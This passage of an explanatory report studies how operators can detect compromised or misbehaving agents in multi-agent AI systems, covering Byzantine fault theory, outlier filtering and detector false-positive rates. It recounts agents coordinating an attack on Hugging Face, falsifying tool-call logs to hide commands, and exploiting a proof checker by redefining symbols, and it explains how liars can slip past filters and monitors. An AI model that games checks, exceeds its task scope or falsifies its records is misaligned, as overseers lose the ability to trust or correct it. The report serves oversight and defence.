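A log of actions can show that an agent attacked Hugging Face, but not that another agent asked it to. The board contained the requests, assignments and handovers. One long-running agent sent hundreds of assignments for the wider effort to fool the scorer, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. But it wasn't a main coordinator of the attack, and its share of all assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July as other coordinators became more active. Removing the most prominent organiser might therefore have done little once the attack was under way.

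The messages also showed agents holding back. One agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent complied. A log of actions alone would not show this exchange, because no email was sent. The agent that objected had probably joined the attack, so a single objection is poor evidence that an agent is following the rules.

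To learn why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues relied on the agents' private reasoning, which an outside observer usually can't see. They had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as having received an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and the researchers didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

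Some agents noted that the attack was outside their task but continued because others were doing it, much as the agent in Check Point's simulated finance team broke its rule after its teammates had. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that this reasoning helped the behaviour spread, but says the strength of the effect is "not yet clear".

Logged tool calls are usually more reliable than an agent's own account, but here agents had tampered with some of the logs. They had found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain these false entries. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out more careful falsification, which would have been harder to detect.

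### AI readers and their mistakes

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators couldn't read them all in the six days they spent at OpenAI. They used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They checked parts of the analysis by hand and found serious mistakes. For example, the model left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception also missed the falsified tool calls.

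The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another copy of the model said the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change, even though those agents were also attackers.

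GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. All or nearly all of the rest ran on an internal research model. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the analysis, but they aren't confident they would have caught one.

The investigators don't give an error rate for the count of 700. They estimate that their data covers slightly over 90% of the activity on the main board, and they know that agents also communicated elsewhere. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove confidential details from the published report.

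OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. According to its technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage. OpenAI replaced the software store and resumed testing on 7 July, but didn't detect the later activity until 19 July, six days after the attack ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

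These alerts came from unusual activity on the network, not from comparing agents with each other. They were enough to show that something was wrong, but not to identify every agent involved. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for its response didn't understand the message board's significance at the time.

### A cheat that others reported

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro at Google DeepMind tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a library of accepted proofs. Their prompt required proofs to be mathematically genuine. But the first accepted proof closed a problem to everyone else, so an agent working honestly could lose it to a faster rival.

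The agents had correctly solved 37 problems in 57 minutes when one of them, called prover-theta, found a flaw in the automatic checker. An agent could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols, without changing its text. The system added each accepted proof to the library, where other agents found the trick and copied it. Within 27 minutes, they had used it to "solve" the remaining 34 problems.

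The researchers sorted the agents into four groups. Because there were 100 agents, the percentages are also counts.

| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the flaw despite the rule |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated or refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware | 62 | Never noticed it |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 14 exploited it and 24 objected. All of them ran on the same model, so an observer couldn't have told from the model which agents would cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but these counts come from one run.

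Competition seems to have influenced the agents that switched to cheating. One decided that the threat of rejection was a bluff after seeing other agents cheat without consequences. Others gave up on genuine proofs after cheating agents took the problems they were working on.

### How far to trust agents that accuse each other

The whistleblowers' claims were much easier to verify than an accusation in Werewolf, because anyone could inspect the proofs. An agent called prover-beta lost a difficult problem, inspected the winning proof in the library and found the redefined symbols. It warned three peers privately, filed formal complaints and stopped working. Prover-rho reproduced the flaw in its own test, confirmed that the checker accepted it, and warned everyone on the public board.

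The complaints had no effect during the run because nobody was monitoring the channel that received them. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) notes that the agents also could not remove a false proof, reopen a problem or block a cheat. Several agents proposed a better checker that would compare the final meaning of each submitted theorem with the original conjecture.

None of the three accounts (Clark, The Next Web and Kumari) gives the number of complaints or how many named an agent that had cheated. The figure of 24 can't be used to calculate the precision of the accusations because it is the number of agents that objected. Some converts also reported the flaw, so filing a report doesn't clear the agent that filed it. One whistleblower suspected that the exercise was a test of its behaviour, and it might have acted differently without that suspicion.

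Agents were far less willing to report during the Hugging Face attack. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some decided it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. The mathematical agents had a complaints channel from the start, which may explain part of the difference. The models and tasks also differed, and many of the agents on OpenAI's board had gone there looking for help with cheating.

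Agents can also accuse an innocent agent. AI Digest's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes an exercise in which agents tried to identify saboteurs and voted out their suspects. Technical problems had made GPT-5 unusually quiet, and the others grew wary of it. DeepSeek-V3.2 then claimed to have found a secret pattern in the blank spaces of a script GPT-5 had written. Every other agent voted with DeepSeek against GPT-5, which was innocent. Their votes added little evidence because they seem to have followed DeepSeek's claim without testing it. An operator should therefore give more weight to one accusation that includes a reproducible test than to many votes without one.

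### What to compare an agent with

Comparing each agent with its group would have worked badly in both cases. Of the 533 agents on OpenAI's board before the attack, at most about 53 didn't join it. A detector that flagged the 50 agents least like the rest might have flagged only agents that stayed out. This is the earlier example of the pair and the trio on a much larger scale, with the rule-breakers as the larger group.

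In the mathematical case, the cheats and the whistleblowers were both minorities. A detector that treated the 62 unaware agents as normal and flagged the other 38 would catch all 14 cheats, but it would also flag 24 of the 86 agents that hadn't cheated. Its precision would be 37% and its false-positive rate 28%. Both kinds of flagged agent had stopped doing ordinary mathematics and started discussing the flaw, so an observer would have to look at what they did with the flaw to tell them apart.

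Written rules don't change when most of the group breaks them. Only the 14 cheats broke DeepMind's rule that proofs must be genuine, not the 24 whistleblowers. The rule is hard to apply because the automatic checker that was supposed to enforce it accepted the false proofs. An observer needs another way to test whether a proof is genuine, such as the comparison of theorems that the agents proposed.

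The rules must also come from outside the group. Agents on OpenAI's message board developed their own rules for holding back or vetoing an action, and one agent took the absence of a hold as permission to explore credentials it had found. Access given for one purpose also isn't permission to use it for another. In May, agents had built an earlier message board with credentials that OpenAI had given them to install software. They didn't exploit any flaw, so a monitor that looked only for unauthorised access would have missed it.

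Whether an agent stayed within the scope of its task is often easier to check. No ExploitGym task required access to Hugging Face's internal systems, so an agent that entered them had exceeded its scope, whatever its peers were doing. But exceeding the scope isn't proof of bad intent. One of the earliest notes OpenAI found came from an agent whose task depended on a file it couldn't reach, so it asked other agents to upload the file. If several agents exceed the scope of the same task, the task may be broken. Checking scope also wouldn't have caught the agents that cheated at mathematics, because submitting proofs was their task.

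Comparing an agent's behaviour with its own past could expose a convert, an agent that starts honestly and then changes. It would also flag prover-beta, which abruptly stopped proving theorems. The agents in the Hugging Face attack may not have had a clean record to compare against. Many joined the attack soon after they first reached the board, and OpenAI says that its research model was trained while agents were already using the earlier board. Unauthorised communication could therefore look normal when compared with that model's past runs.

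Comparing the whole group with its own past can be more informative. DeepMind's agents solved about 0.65 problems a minute before the flaw was discovered and 1.26 a minute afterwards, even though the remaining problems were probably harder on average. An operator who noticed the jump could have paused the run and inspected the latest proofs without suspecting any particular agent.

A separate group known to be clean avoids many of these problems, but the operator has to create it. The agents that never used OpenAI's board greatly outnumbered those that did, but they may not be suitable. The same store also held about 18.8 million entries that weren't messages, and Wijk and colleagues believe that most of them came from attempts to cheat on security tasks. Some of those attempts may have come from agents that never joined the board.

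A better comparison would use the same model and tasks, block communication between agents, and have people verify a sample of the runs. For the mathematical agents, the operator could repair the checker and run the same 71 problems again. The first run already produced 37 genuine proofs, and an anomaly detector trained on them might flag redefined symbols. It might also flag an honest proof that used an unfamiliar method, so someone would still have to check whether each flagged proof established the original conjecture.

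## When can the compromised agent be identified at all?

If an observer would receive exactly the same messages whichever agent was lying, it can't identify the liar from those messages, however good its detector is. Decades ago, computer scientists worked out when this happens for machines that exchange messages under fixed rules. Their results limit what an agent can learn from its peers' messages alone, although language-model agents break some of the assumptions behind those results.

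### Three agents and one liar

Suppose agents in the line game could also send private messages. Agent P tells Q and R where to meet, and Q and R then tell each other what P said. Q hears "10" from P, but R reports that P said "18". If there is one liar, it could be either P or R.

| Message | If R is lying | If P is lying |
|---|---|---|
| P tells Q | 10 | 10 |
| P tells R | 10 | 18 |
| R tells Q that P said | 18 | 18 |

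Q sees only the first and third messages, which are the same in both cases, so it can't tell who is lying.

The ambiguity also prevents agreement. Q should go to 10 as instructed if P is honest, and because Q can't distinguish the two cases, it has to go to 10 in both. By the same reasoning, R has to go to 18 whenever P tells it 18. So when P is the liar, the two honest agents end up in different places.

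In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease present this problem as a story about an army with traitors among its generals, the source of the term "Byzantine agent". They warn that informal arguments about such problems are often wrong, and refer readers to a rigorous proof. According to Microsoft's page on their 1980 paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, people had generally assumed until then that three processors were enough to tolerate a fault in one of them.

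With $N$ agents, of which $B$ are Byzantine, and no signatures on the messages, agreement is possible only if

$$N \ge 3B + 1.$$

The general rule follows from the case of three agents. Suppose someone had a method that let six agents agree despite two liars. Three agents could use it, each playing two of the six parts. A single liar among them would control only two parts, so the method would still work. But three agents can't agree despite one liar, so no such method exists. Four agents are enough to withstand one liar, seven for two, and ten for three.

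### Agreeing without knowing who lied

Four agents can agree even if one of them is lying, without knowing which one. For example, P sends a number to Q, R and S, who each pass it on to the other two. Each of the three then adopts the majority value, or a fixed default if there is no majority.

Suppose P tells Q the number 10, R reports that P said 10, and S reports that P said 18. Q settles on 10, as does every other honest agent, but Q doesn't know whether S misreported P's message or P really sent S a different number. If there is only one liar, Q can at least clear R, because P and S contradict each other. If P is the liar, S knows it, since Q and R both report 10 and can't both be lying. S can accuse P, but a lying S would make the same accusation.

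Digital signatures make some lies provable. A signature is a code that only the sender can produce and anyone can check. If P signs "10" for Q and "18" for R, Q and R can compare messages and prove to anyone that P contradicted itself. If R claims that P said "18" but has no signed message to show, Q can ignore the claim. With signatures, three agents can agree even if one is compromised, and Lamport and colleagues give a method that works for any number of compromised agents.

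A signature doesn't expose an agent that tells everyone the same lie. It proves who wrote a message, not whether the message is true.

*Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance* (2025) defines a "proof of guilt" against an agent as a set of messages that could not occur in any run in which that agent followed the protocol.

The number of such proofs an investigator can obtain depends on protocol details that don't affect agreement. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *BFT Protocol Forensics*, compared protocols that let $3t+1$ agents agree despite up to $t$ liars. They asked what an investigator could prove if more than $t$ agents lied and honest agents reached conflicting decisions. In a signed version of PBFT, a classic protocol, the investigator can convict $t+1$ liars using one honest agent's record, as long as no more than $2t$ agents lied. Another version replaces some signatures with authentication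 codes, which can prove who sent a message only to its recipient, so the investigator can't convict anyone even with the records of all the honest agents.

The figure $t+1$ comes from counting votes. With four agents and $t=1$, a decision needs three signed votes. If two conflicting decisions each have three votes, at least two of the four agents must have signed both, which an honest agent never does within one round of voting. The argument is more complicated when the votes come from different rounds.

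A group just large enough to agree despite liars may be too small to identify them. When a network delivers every message within a known time, signatures let $2t+1$ agents agree despite $t$ liars. Sheng and colleagues prove that if agreement fails in any such protocol, even an investigator with access to every agent's records can convict at most one liar.

These guarantees apply only after agreement has failed. *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2023) defines accountable consensus as requiring agreement when fewer than a third of the agents are Byzantine and, if honest agents decide differently, requiring every honest agent to eventually name at least a third of the group as faulty. A liar that tries and fails to disrupt the group may never be named. *Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance* points out that honest agents may also disagree about which agents they have proved guilty.

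### Why colluding liars require more paths

In a sparse network, an agent learns about distant agents only through intermediaries, any of which might lie. Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo (2010), in *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks*, calculated how many separate paths an agent needs to catch them. Their agents follow the averaging rule from DeGroot's model, with an extra term for misbehaviour:

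$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + u(t).$$

Here $x(t)$ lists every agent's position in round $t$, and $A$ contains the weights the agents give one another. An agent's entry in $u(t)$ is zero as long as the agent follows the rule, and the agent is misbehaving if that entry is ever nonzero. Every agent sends the same value to all its neighbours.

The observer is one of the agents. It knows the rule and sees its neighbours' values, but not the positions of agents further away. It can detect misbehaviour if its observations could not have come from a run in which every agent followed the rule, whatever the starting positions. It can identify the culprits if only one set of suspects could have produced those observations.

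Whether an observer can identify compromised agents depends on the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. This equals the number of paths with no shared intermediary between the worst-connected pair of agents. An observer needs a connectivity of $2k+1$ to identify $k$ colluding liars, but only $k+1$ to identify $k$ agents that malfunction independently.

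| Connectivity | Colluding liars it can detect | Colluding liars it can identify | Independent faulty agents it can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose the observer learns about a distant part of the network through only two intermediaries. If both lie, they can invent consistent behaviour for everyone beyond them, and the observer notices nothing. If only one lies, their reports conflict, so the observer knows that something is wrong. But a liar that knows the rule can choose values that would also make sense if the other intermediary were lying, so the observer can't tell which one is. A third path lets the observer identify a single liar. In general, the observer needs $2k+1$ paths to identify $k$ liars, because with only $2k$, the $k$ liars and the $k$ honest agents could give equally consistent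 accounts.

Agents that malfunction independently don't know the state of the network and can't coordinate, so their errors almost never combine into a consistent but false account, and $k+1$ paths are enough. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that these thresholds hold for almost every choice of weights, though the exceptions could still hide the misbehaving agents.

Chains, trees and stars have a connectivity of 1, so an agent in one of these networks can't be sure of detecting even a single liar. An outside monitor that reads every agent's messages directly avoids this limit because it doesn't rely on other agents to relay them.

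In the line game, every agent also sees all the others. If they were all supposed to follow a known averaging rule, identification would be easy. Suppose four agents at 10, 10, 11 and 18 must give every position equal weight. Each should move to 12.25, so one round is enough to identify an agent that stays at 18. Pasqualetti and colleagues note that in a fully connected network, an honest agent can identify any number of misbehaving agents this way.

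An agent can still lie about where it started. If it claims to start at 18 when its true position is 10, and then follows the rule, nobody can detect the lie from its later moves. With four equally weighted agents, the lie shifts the final position by 2. The others could become suspicious only if they knew which starting positions were plausible. This may be the most useful lie available to an agent whose job is to report information only it can see, such as the contents of a private database.

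### What changes with language models

These methods rely on knowing what an honest agent would do. Lamport and colleagues note that majority voting assumes all working processors produce the same output from the same input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two honest copies can answer the same question differently. An honest agent might stay at 18 when an averaging rule would move it to 12.25. Almost no single move therefore proves that an agent is compromised, and the observer has to rely on likelihood ratios instead.

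Even contradictory messages are weaker evidence of compromise in a language model than in ordinary software, because a confused model could sincerely tell one peer "10" and another "18". Signatures would prove that it sent both messages, but not that anyone had tampered with it. A system designer can prevent an agent from telling its peers different things, whatever the cause, by having ordinary software deliver the same copy of each message to every agent.

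An honest agent can also give a wrong answer. The theory calls every kind of fault "Byzantine", because its aim is to reach agreement whatever the cause. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, use the word for both adversaries and agents that follow the protocol but make mistakes, and treat the two as indistinguishable to their peers. That makes sense when a group only needs the right answer, but an observer looking for a compromised agent has to tell the two apart.

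The bounds also assume a limit on how many agents can be compromised at once. Agents that run on the same model or read the same poisoned document can go wrong together. In the Hugging Face attack, about 58% of the agents that used the message board took part, far above the classical limit of one third.

### Saboteurs that block agreement

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested how language-model agents perform when some of them are Byzantine. Each honest agent started with a whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, all agents broadcast a proposed number and a justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result was valid only if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

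The agents often failed to reach valid agreement even without a saboteur. Across two models and groups of 4 to 16 agents, only 41.6% of runs succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller one, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Warning Qwen3-14B agents that Byzantine agents might be present lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

Berdoz and colleagues then put eight honest Qwen3-14B agents with one to four Byzantine ones and ran each combination 25 times. Valid agreement became much rarer, even with one Byzantine agent. Most failed runs reached the time limit without a decision, and the group rarely stopped on an invalid result.

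Groups with one, two or three Byzantine agents satisfied $N \ge 3B+1$. The group with four had 12 agents, one fewer than the bound requires. But the bound is necessary only when Byzantine agents can send different messages to different agents, and here they had to send everyone the same message. They also never had enough votes to keep a game going if all eight honest agents wanted to stop.

Some of the harm may have come from the instructions. One line of the honest agents' prompt required all agents to propose the same value to win, while another required this only of the honest ones. An agent that followed the first line might have kept waiting for a saboteur to agree.

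Around 40% of the warned groups failed to reach valid agreement even with no saboteur present, so such a failure is only weak evidence of sabotage.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found similar failures with a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. They put 15 honest agents in a fully connected network with varying numbers of Byzantine agents, some pushing towards low numbers and others towards high ones. The bound allows up to seven Byzantine agents in such a group, but agreement often failed with far fewer. In one set of tests, with ten runs per condition, the honest agents agreed in 70% of runs with no Byzantine agents, 10% with two and 30% with four. With six, the honest agents never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

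This doesn't contradict the theory, because the bound implies only that some method of reaching agreement exists. Agents prompted to cooperate may not find it.

### Filtering instead of accusing

A group that can't identify the compromised agent may still be able to limit that agent's influence. If agents simply average the numbers they receive, one agent that never changes its number eventually draws all the others to that number. A filter prevents this by having each agent ignore the most extreme numbers it receives.

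Suppose an honest agent at 10 hears 9, 11, 12 and 20, and knows that at most one of these comes from a liar. It discards the lowest and the highest, then averages the other two with its own number:

$$\frac{10 + 11 + 12}{3} = 11, \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \frac{10 + 9 + 11 + 12 + 20}{5} = 12.4.$$

The agent has discarded the honest 9 along with the 20. It hasn't accused either sender, and it will listen to both again in the next round. A wrong decision therefore does much less harm than permanently removing an honest teammate.

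The filter works because a false number can pass only if it falls within the range of the honest ones. If the other three numbers stay the same, the liar has little influence whatever number it reports.

| Liar's number | Plain average | Filtered average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| 20 | 12.4 | 11.0 |

The filter limits the effect of extreme values, so the liar gains no more by saying 20 than by saying 12. But the liar can still move the result anywhere between 10 and 11, which can prevent exact agreement. In the line game, the group fails if its members end one step apart.

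To withstand $B$ lying agents, each agent discards the $B$ lowest and $B$ highest numbers it receives, so it must hear from at least $2B+1$ others to have any left. If some agents aren't directly connected, the links must also be arranged so that discarding numbers doesn't leave two groups ignoring each other.

When Anand and Pappas added the filter to their fully connected groups, agreement rose to about 100%. It stayed there even with more Byzantine agents than the bound allows, because these agents proposed extreme numbers, which the filter removes. The Byzantine agents didn't know about the filter, and Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary could evade it by proposing numbers within the range of the honest agents' numbers.

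Operators rarely know exactly how many agents are Byzantine, so Anand and Pappas also tried discarding six numbers from each end when there were only zero, two or four Byzantine agents. All ten runs in each condition ended in agreement, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% without the filter. The improvement with no Byzantine agents suggests that some of the filter's benefit does not come from countering sabotage. Discarding twelve numbers leaves each agent with only a few, all close together, which makes it easier to settle on one.

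In a sparser network that met the theoretical condition for up to four Byzantine agents, the honest agents often agreed without the filter, and adding it helped little. All these tests also count agreement on any number as a success. That suits a game in which any number is as good as another, but the tests don't show that a filter helps agents find a correct answer.

An operator could record whose numbers the filter discards and suspect any agent whose numbers are discarded in every round. But an honest agent that rarely changes its number could have the same record.

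### Filtering answers by checking them

Written answers can't be sorted from lowest to highest like numbers, so Lee and colleagues replaced the numerical filter with a judgement of quality. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent answers a question, then scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers from 0 to 1 for correctness. It discards up to $F$ of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own, where $F$ is the largest number of unreliable neighbours it expects. It then reads the remaining answers and revises its own. In the tests, the agents repeated this exchange six times.

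The network needs enough links that it can't split into isolated parts when each agent discards $F$ messages. Lee and colleagues require that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with at least $F+1$ neighbours outside that group.

They compared SAC with CP-WBFT, an earlier method that relies on each agent's stated confidence in its answer. Most tests used four strong agents, two weak but honest ones, and one adversary that gave poor answers and claimed complete confidence. The HMMT-25 test used four strong agents and three adversaries. The table shows how the strong agents' accuracy changed on mathematics problems in fully connected networks.

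| Problems and strong model | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| MATH sample, GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

CP-WBFT is vulnerable to the false confidence this adversary uses, so the size of SAC's lead isn't surprising. It is more useful to compare SAC's results with the strong agents' accuracy before they read anyone else's answers, which was slightly higher than their accuracy after SAC in three of these four tests. Weak agents generally improved, rising from 42% to 55% on MATH-500, for example. A strong agent might sometimes do better to ignore the group. SAC also requires 91 model calls per question with seven agents, compared with seven calls if each agent answered separately.

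In the HMMT-25 result, three of the seven agents are adversaries, which is more than the classical bound allows. That bound applies when an agent can rely only on what its peers tell it. In the example with P, Q and R, Q could resolve the contradiction if it could check for itself where the group should meet. Likewise, an agent that can check a mathematical solution doesn't need honest agents to outnumber the liars by two to one.

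This also makes SAC dependent on how well the agents can check answers. It guarantees that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scored answer from a reliable agent. The agent assigns these scores itself, so the guarantee means little if it judges answers poorly. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent could give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong. They tested only groups of seven or nine agents, with one kind of adversary and questions that have a definite answer.

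### Where filtering doesn't apply

Many teams produce plans, reports or code, which have no order from low to high and may have no single scoring standard. If three agents propose different database designs, the one that differs most may be the best. A judge could score the designs, but a manipulative agent, like those Xie and colleagues planted, could write a persuasive case for an inferior one. Text can also carry instructions. An agent has to read a message to score it, so a planted instruction may take effect before the filter discards the message.

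Filtering out a compromised agent's messages also doesn't stop it from deleting a file or copying customer data. To prevent that, its operator has to restrict what it can do, which may require deciding which agent to restrict.

Filtering can also suppress the only agent with the right answer. Suppose the 20 in the earlier example came from an honest agent that alone had read an updated instruction to meet at 20. Its peers would discard its number in every round and agree on a point near 11. SAC could keep the agent's answer, but only if its peers recognised it as correct, which is least likely when they lack the agent's information. The agent therefore needs to give its peers something they can verify, such as the instruction itself, which it cannot do if the filter passes on only numbers.

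## How often would a detector accuse the wrong agent?

Before restricting or removing an agent, an operator needs to know how likely the accusation is to be right. Published scores rarely measure this, because most tests contain a much larger share of attacks than a working system would.

In Gosmar and Dahl's trip-planning test, half the messages were attacks. Their best monitor caught 84% of the attacks and flagged 11.4% of the harmless messages, so 88% of its flags were right.

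Now suppose that only 1 message in 100 is an attack. Out of 10,000 messages, 100 are attacks, and the monitor catches 84 of them. It also flags 11.4% of the 9,900 harmless messages, or 1,129. Only 84 of the 1,213 flagged messages are attacks, so precision is 7%.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of messages are attacks, $R$ is recall and $F$ is the false-positive rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) F}.$$

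Recall and the false-positive rate are the same in every row of this table. Only the share of attacks changes.

| Share of messages that are attacks | Precision | False flags per attack caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 45% | 1.2 | 0.59 |
| 2% | 13% | 6.7 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 7% | 13 | 0.13 |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 136 | 0.01 |

If 1 message in 100 is an attack, catching every attack would raise precision only from 7% to 8%. Reaching 50% would require cutting the false-positive rate from 11.4% to about 0.85%.

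Computer security researchers have known about this problem for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a hypothetical small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that flagged all 20 intrusion records could raise only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records. Lowering recall to 70% at the same false-alarm rate would reduce the share of real alarms only to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, not recall, limits how useful such a detector can be.

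He knew of no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of industrial plant operators suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its alerts were false.

Several studies have applied this reasoning to AI. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) examines language models that judge whether another model's output hides an intention such as manipulation. The judges' precision fell sharply when only 5% of outputs hid such an intention, and most judges also missed many real cases. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour, assumes a base rate of 8%. It sets minimums of 70% for precision and 75% for recall. At that base rate, meeting both requires a false-positive rate below about 3%. None of the models tested met both minimums.

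*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls after a session ends. One detector, which combined the tools an agent used with general features of its behaviour, had an AUC of 87.9%. If attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, it would have raised 12 false alerts for every true one. In the eleven earlier evaluations the paper audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none varied that share.

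### From flagged messages to accused agents

If an honest agent sends 20 messages and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that the monitor clears all 20 is $0.886^{20}$, or 9%. It would therefore flag about 91% of such agents at least once.

The monitor's errors are unlikely to be independent, because an agent's role, model and writing style usually stay the same from one message to the next. In the extreme case, the monitor would flag every message from 11.4% of honest agents and none from the others. The false-positive rate per message would be the same, but the monitor would wrongly flag 11.4% of honest agents instead of 91%. Each of those agents would have 20 flags against it, which would look like overwhelming evidence.

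False flags clustered in this way in Gosmar and Dahl's longer conversations. Their behavioural check flagged 22% of harmless messages, but only half of the harmless conversations contained a false flag. Those conversations all had legitimately repeated questions. If the errors had been independent, about nine in ten harmless conversations would have contained a false flag.

An operator can reduce false accusations by waiting for several flags before accusing an agent. The next table assumes independent errors and 20 messages per agent. It compares honest agents with an aggressive insider, which sends ten attack messages, and a cautious one, which sends three.

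| Flags needed for an accusation | Honest agents accused | Aggressive insiders caught | Cautious insiders caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 40% | Over 99% | 93% |
| 5 | 7% | Over 99% | 46% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 98% | 8% |

Requiring seven flags protects nearly all honest agents and still catches most aggressive insiders, but it misses 92% of the cautious ones. It also works much less well if the monitor's errors are correlated. If the monitor always flags the same 11.4% of honest agents, they all reach seven flags, so the operator wrongly accuses over 20 times as many agents as expected from the table. The number of flags required should also depend on how much an agent writes, since an honest agent that sends 100 messages would collect about 11 flags on average.

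Running the same monitor again may add no evidence. Gosmar and Dahl ran Gemma 4 twice on all 1,000 messages and got identical scores. A different monitor would help only if it made different mistakes, which is less likely if both run on the same model.

Raising the cut-off for flagging each message also reduces false alarms but increases misses, and F1 on balanced data is a poor guide to setting it. The lower cut-offs that improved Qwen3's F1 in Gosmar and Dahl's test would reduce its precision from about 20% to 15% if 1 message in 100 were an attack. The 20% is uncertain because it is based on only four false flags among 244 harmless messages. With the margin of error on the false-positive rate alone, precision could be anywhere from about 11% to 50%.

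In *DART*, Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026) measured the trade-off for whole agents. Their simulated system checks each agent's completed tasks, scores how suspicious its recent work has been, and permanently quarantines any agent whose score reaches a threshold. With a low threshold, the system caught malicious agents after 7.3 rounds on average but quarantined 13.2% of honest ones. Higher thresholds eliminated the wrongful quarantines, but detection took up to 15.7 rounds. Basing the score on more past tasks also slowed detection, from 6.1 rounds with three tasks to 48 with twenty.

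### The agents a detector gets wrong

These calculations assume that all honest agents are equally likely to be falsely accused, but some, such as an agent that correctly disagrees with the rest, are much more likely to be accused than others. Suppose eight agents review a software update. Seven approve it because it passes the automatic tests, while the eighth keeps objecting because it has found a flaw that the tests miss. A detector that compares each agent with its group, as BlindGuard does, would probably give the eighth agent the highest suspicion score.

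Such errors can outnumber correct accusations even if dissent is uncommon. Suppose 1 agent in 100 is an insider and 5 in 100 are honest dissenters. A detector that flags all persistent objectors and no other agents would accuse five innocent agents for every insider. Asking an objecting agent to demonstrate the flaw it claims to see would be much more informative than counting its objections.

A victim that repeats a falsehood can look more suspicious than the agent that invented it. Suppose a compromised agent falsely tells a purchasing agent that a supplier has gone bankrupt, and the purchasing agent passes this on to four other agents. A monitor that flags false statements could flag the attacker once and the victim four times. Those flags may help the operator stop the rumour, but removing the purchasing agent would leave the compromised agent in place.

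An agent can also attract suspicion when an attack on it fails. The main detector in Abbasi and colleagues' study flagged 22% of sessions in which an attack failed, compared with 12% of ordinary harmless sessions.

A specialist agent's ordinary work may resemble an attack. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to download Python from its official website. When security software blocked one download tool, the agent switched to another, much as a human intruder would. Over one week in June 2026, rules against accessing stored credentials accounted for 56% of the blocks that coding agents triggered on Sophos customers' machines, counted by machine. Sophos sells the software that applied these rules, and its short sample can't show how often honest agents trigger them. Sophos argues that some of the rules should stay because the activity is risky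 whoever carries it out.

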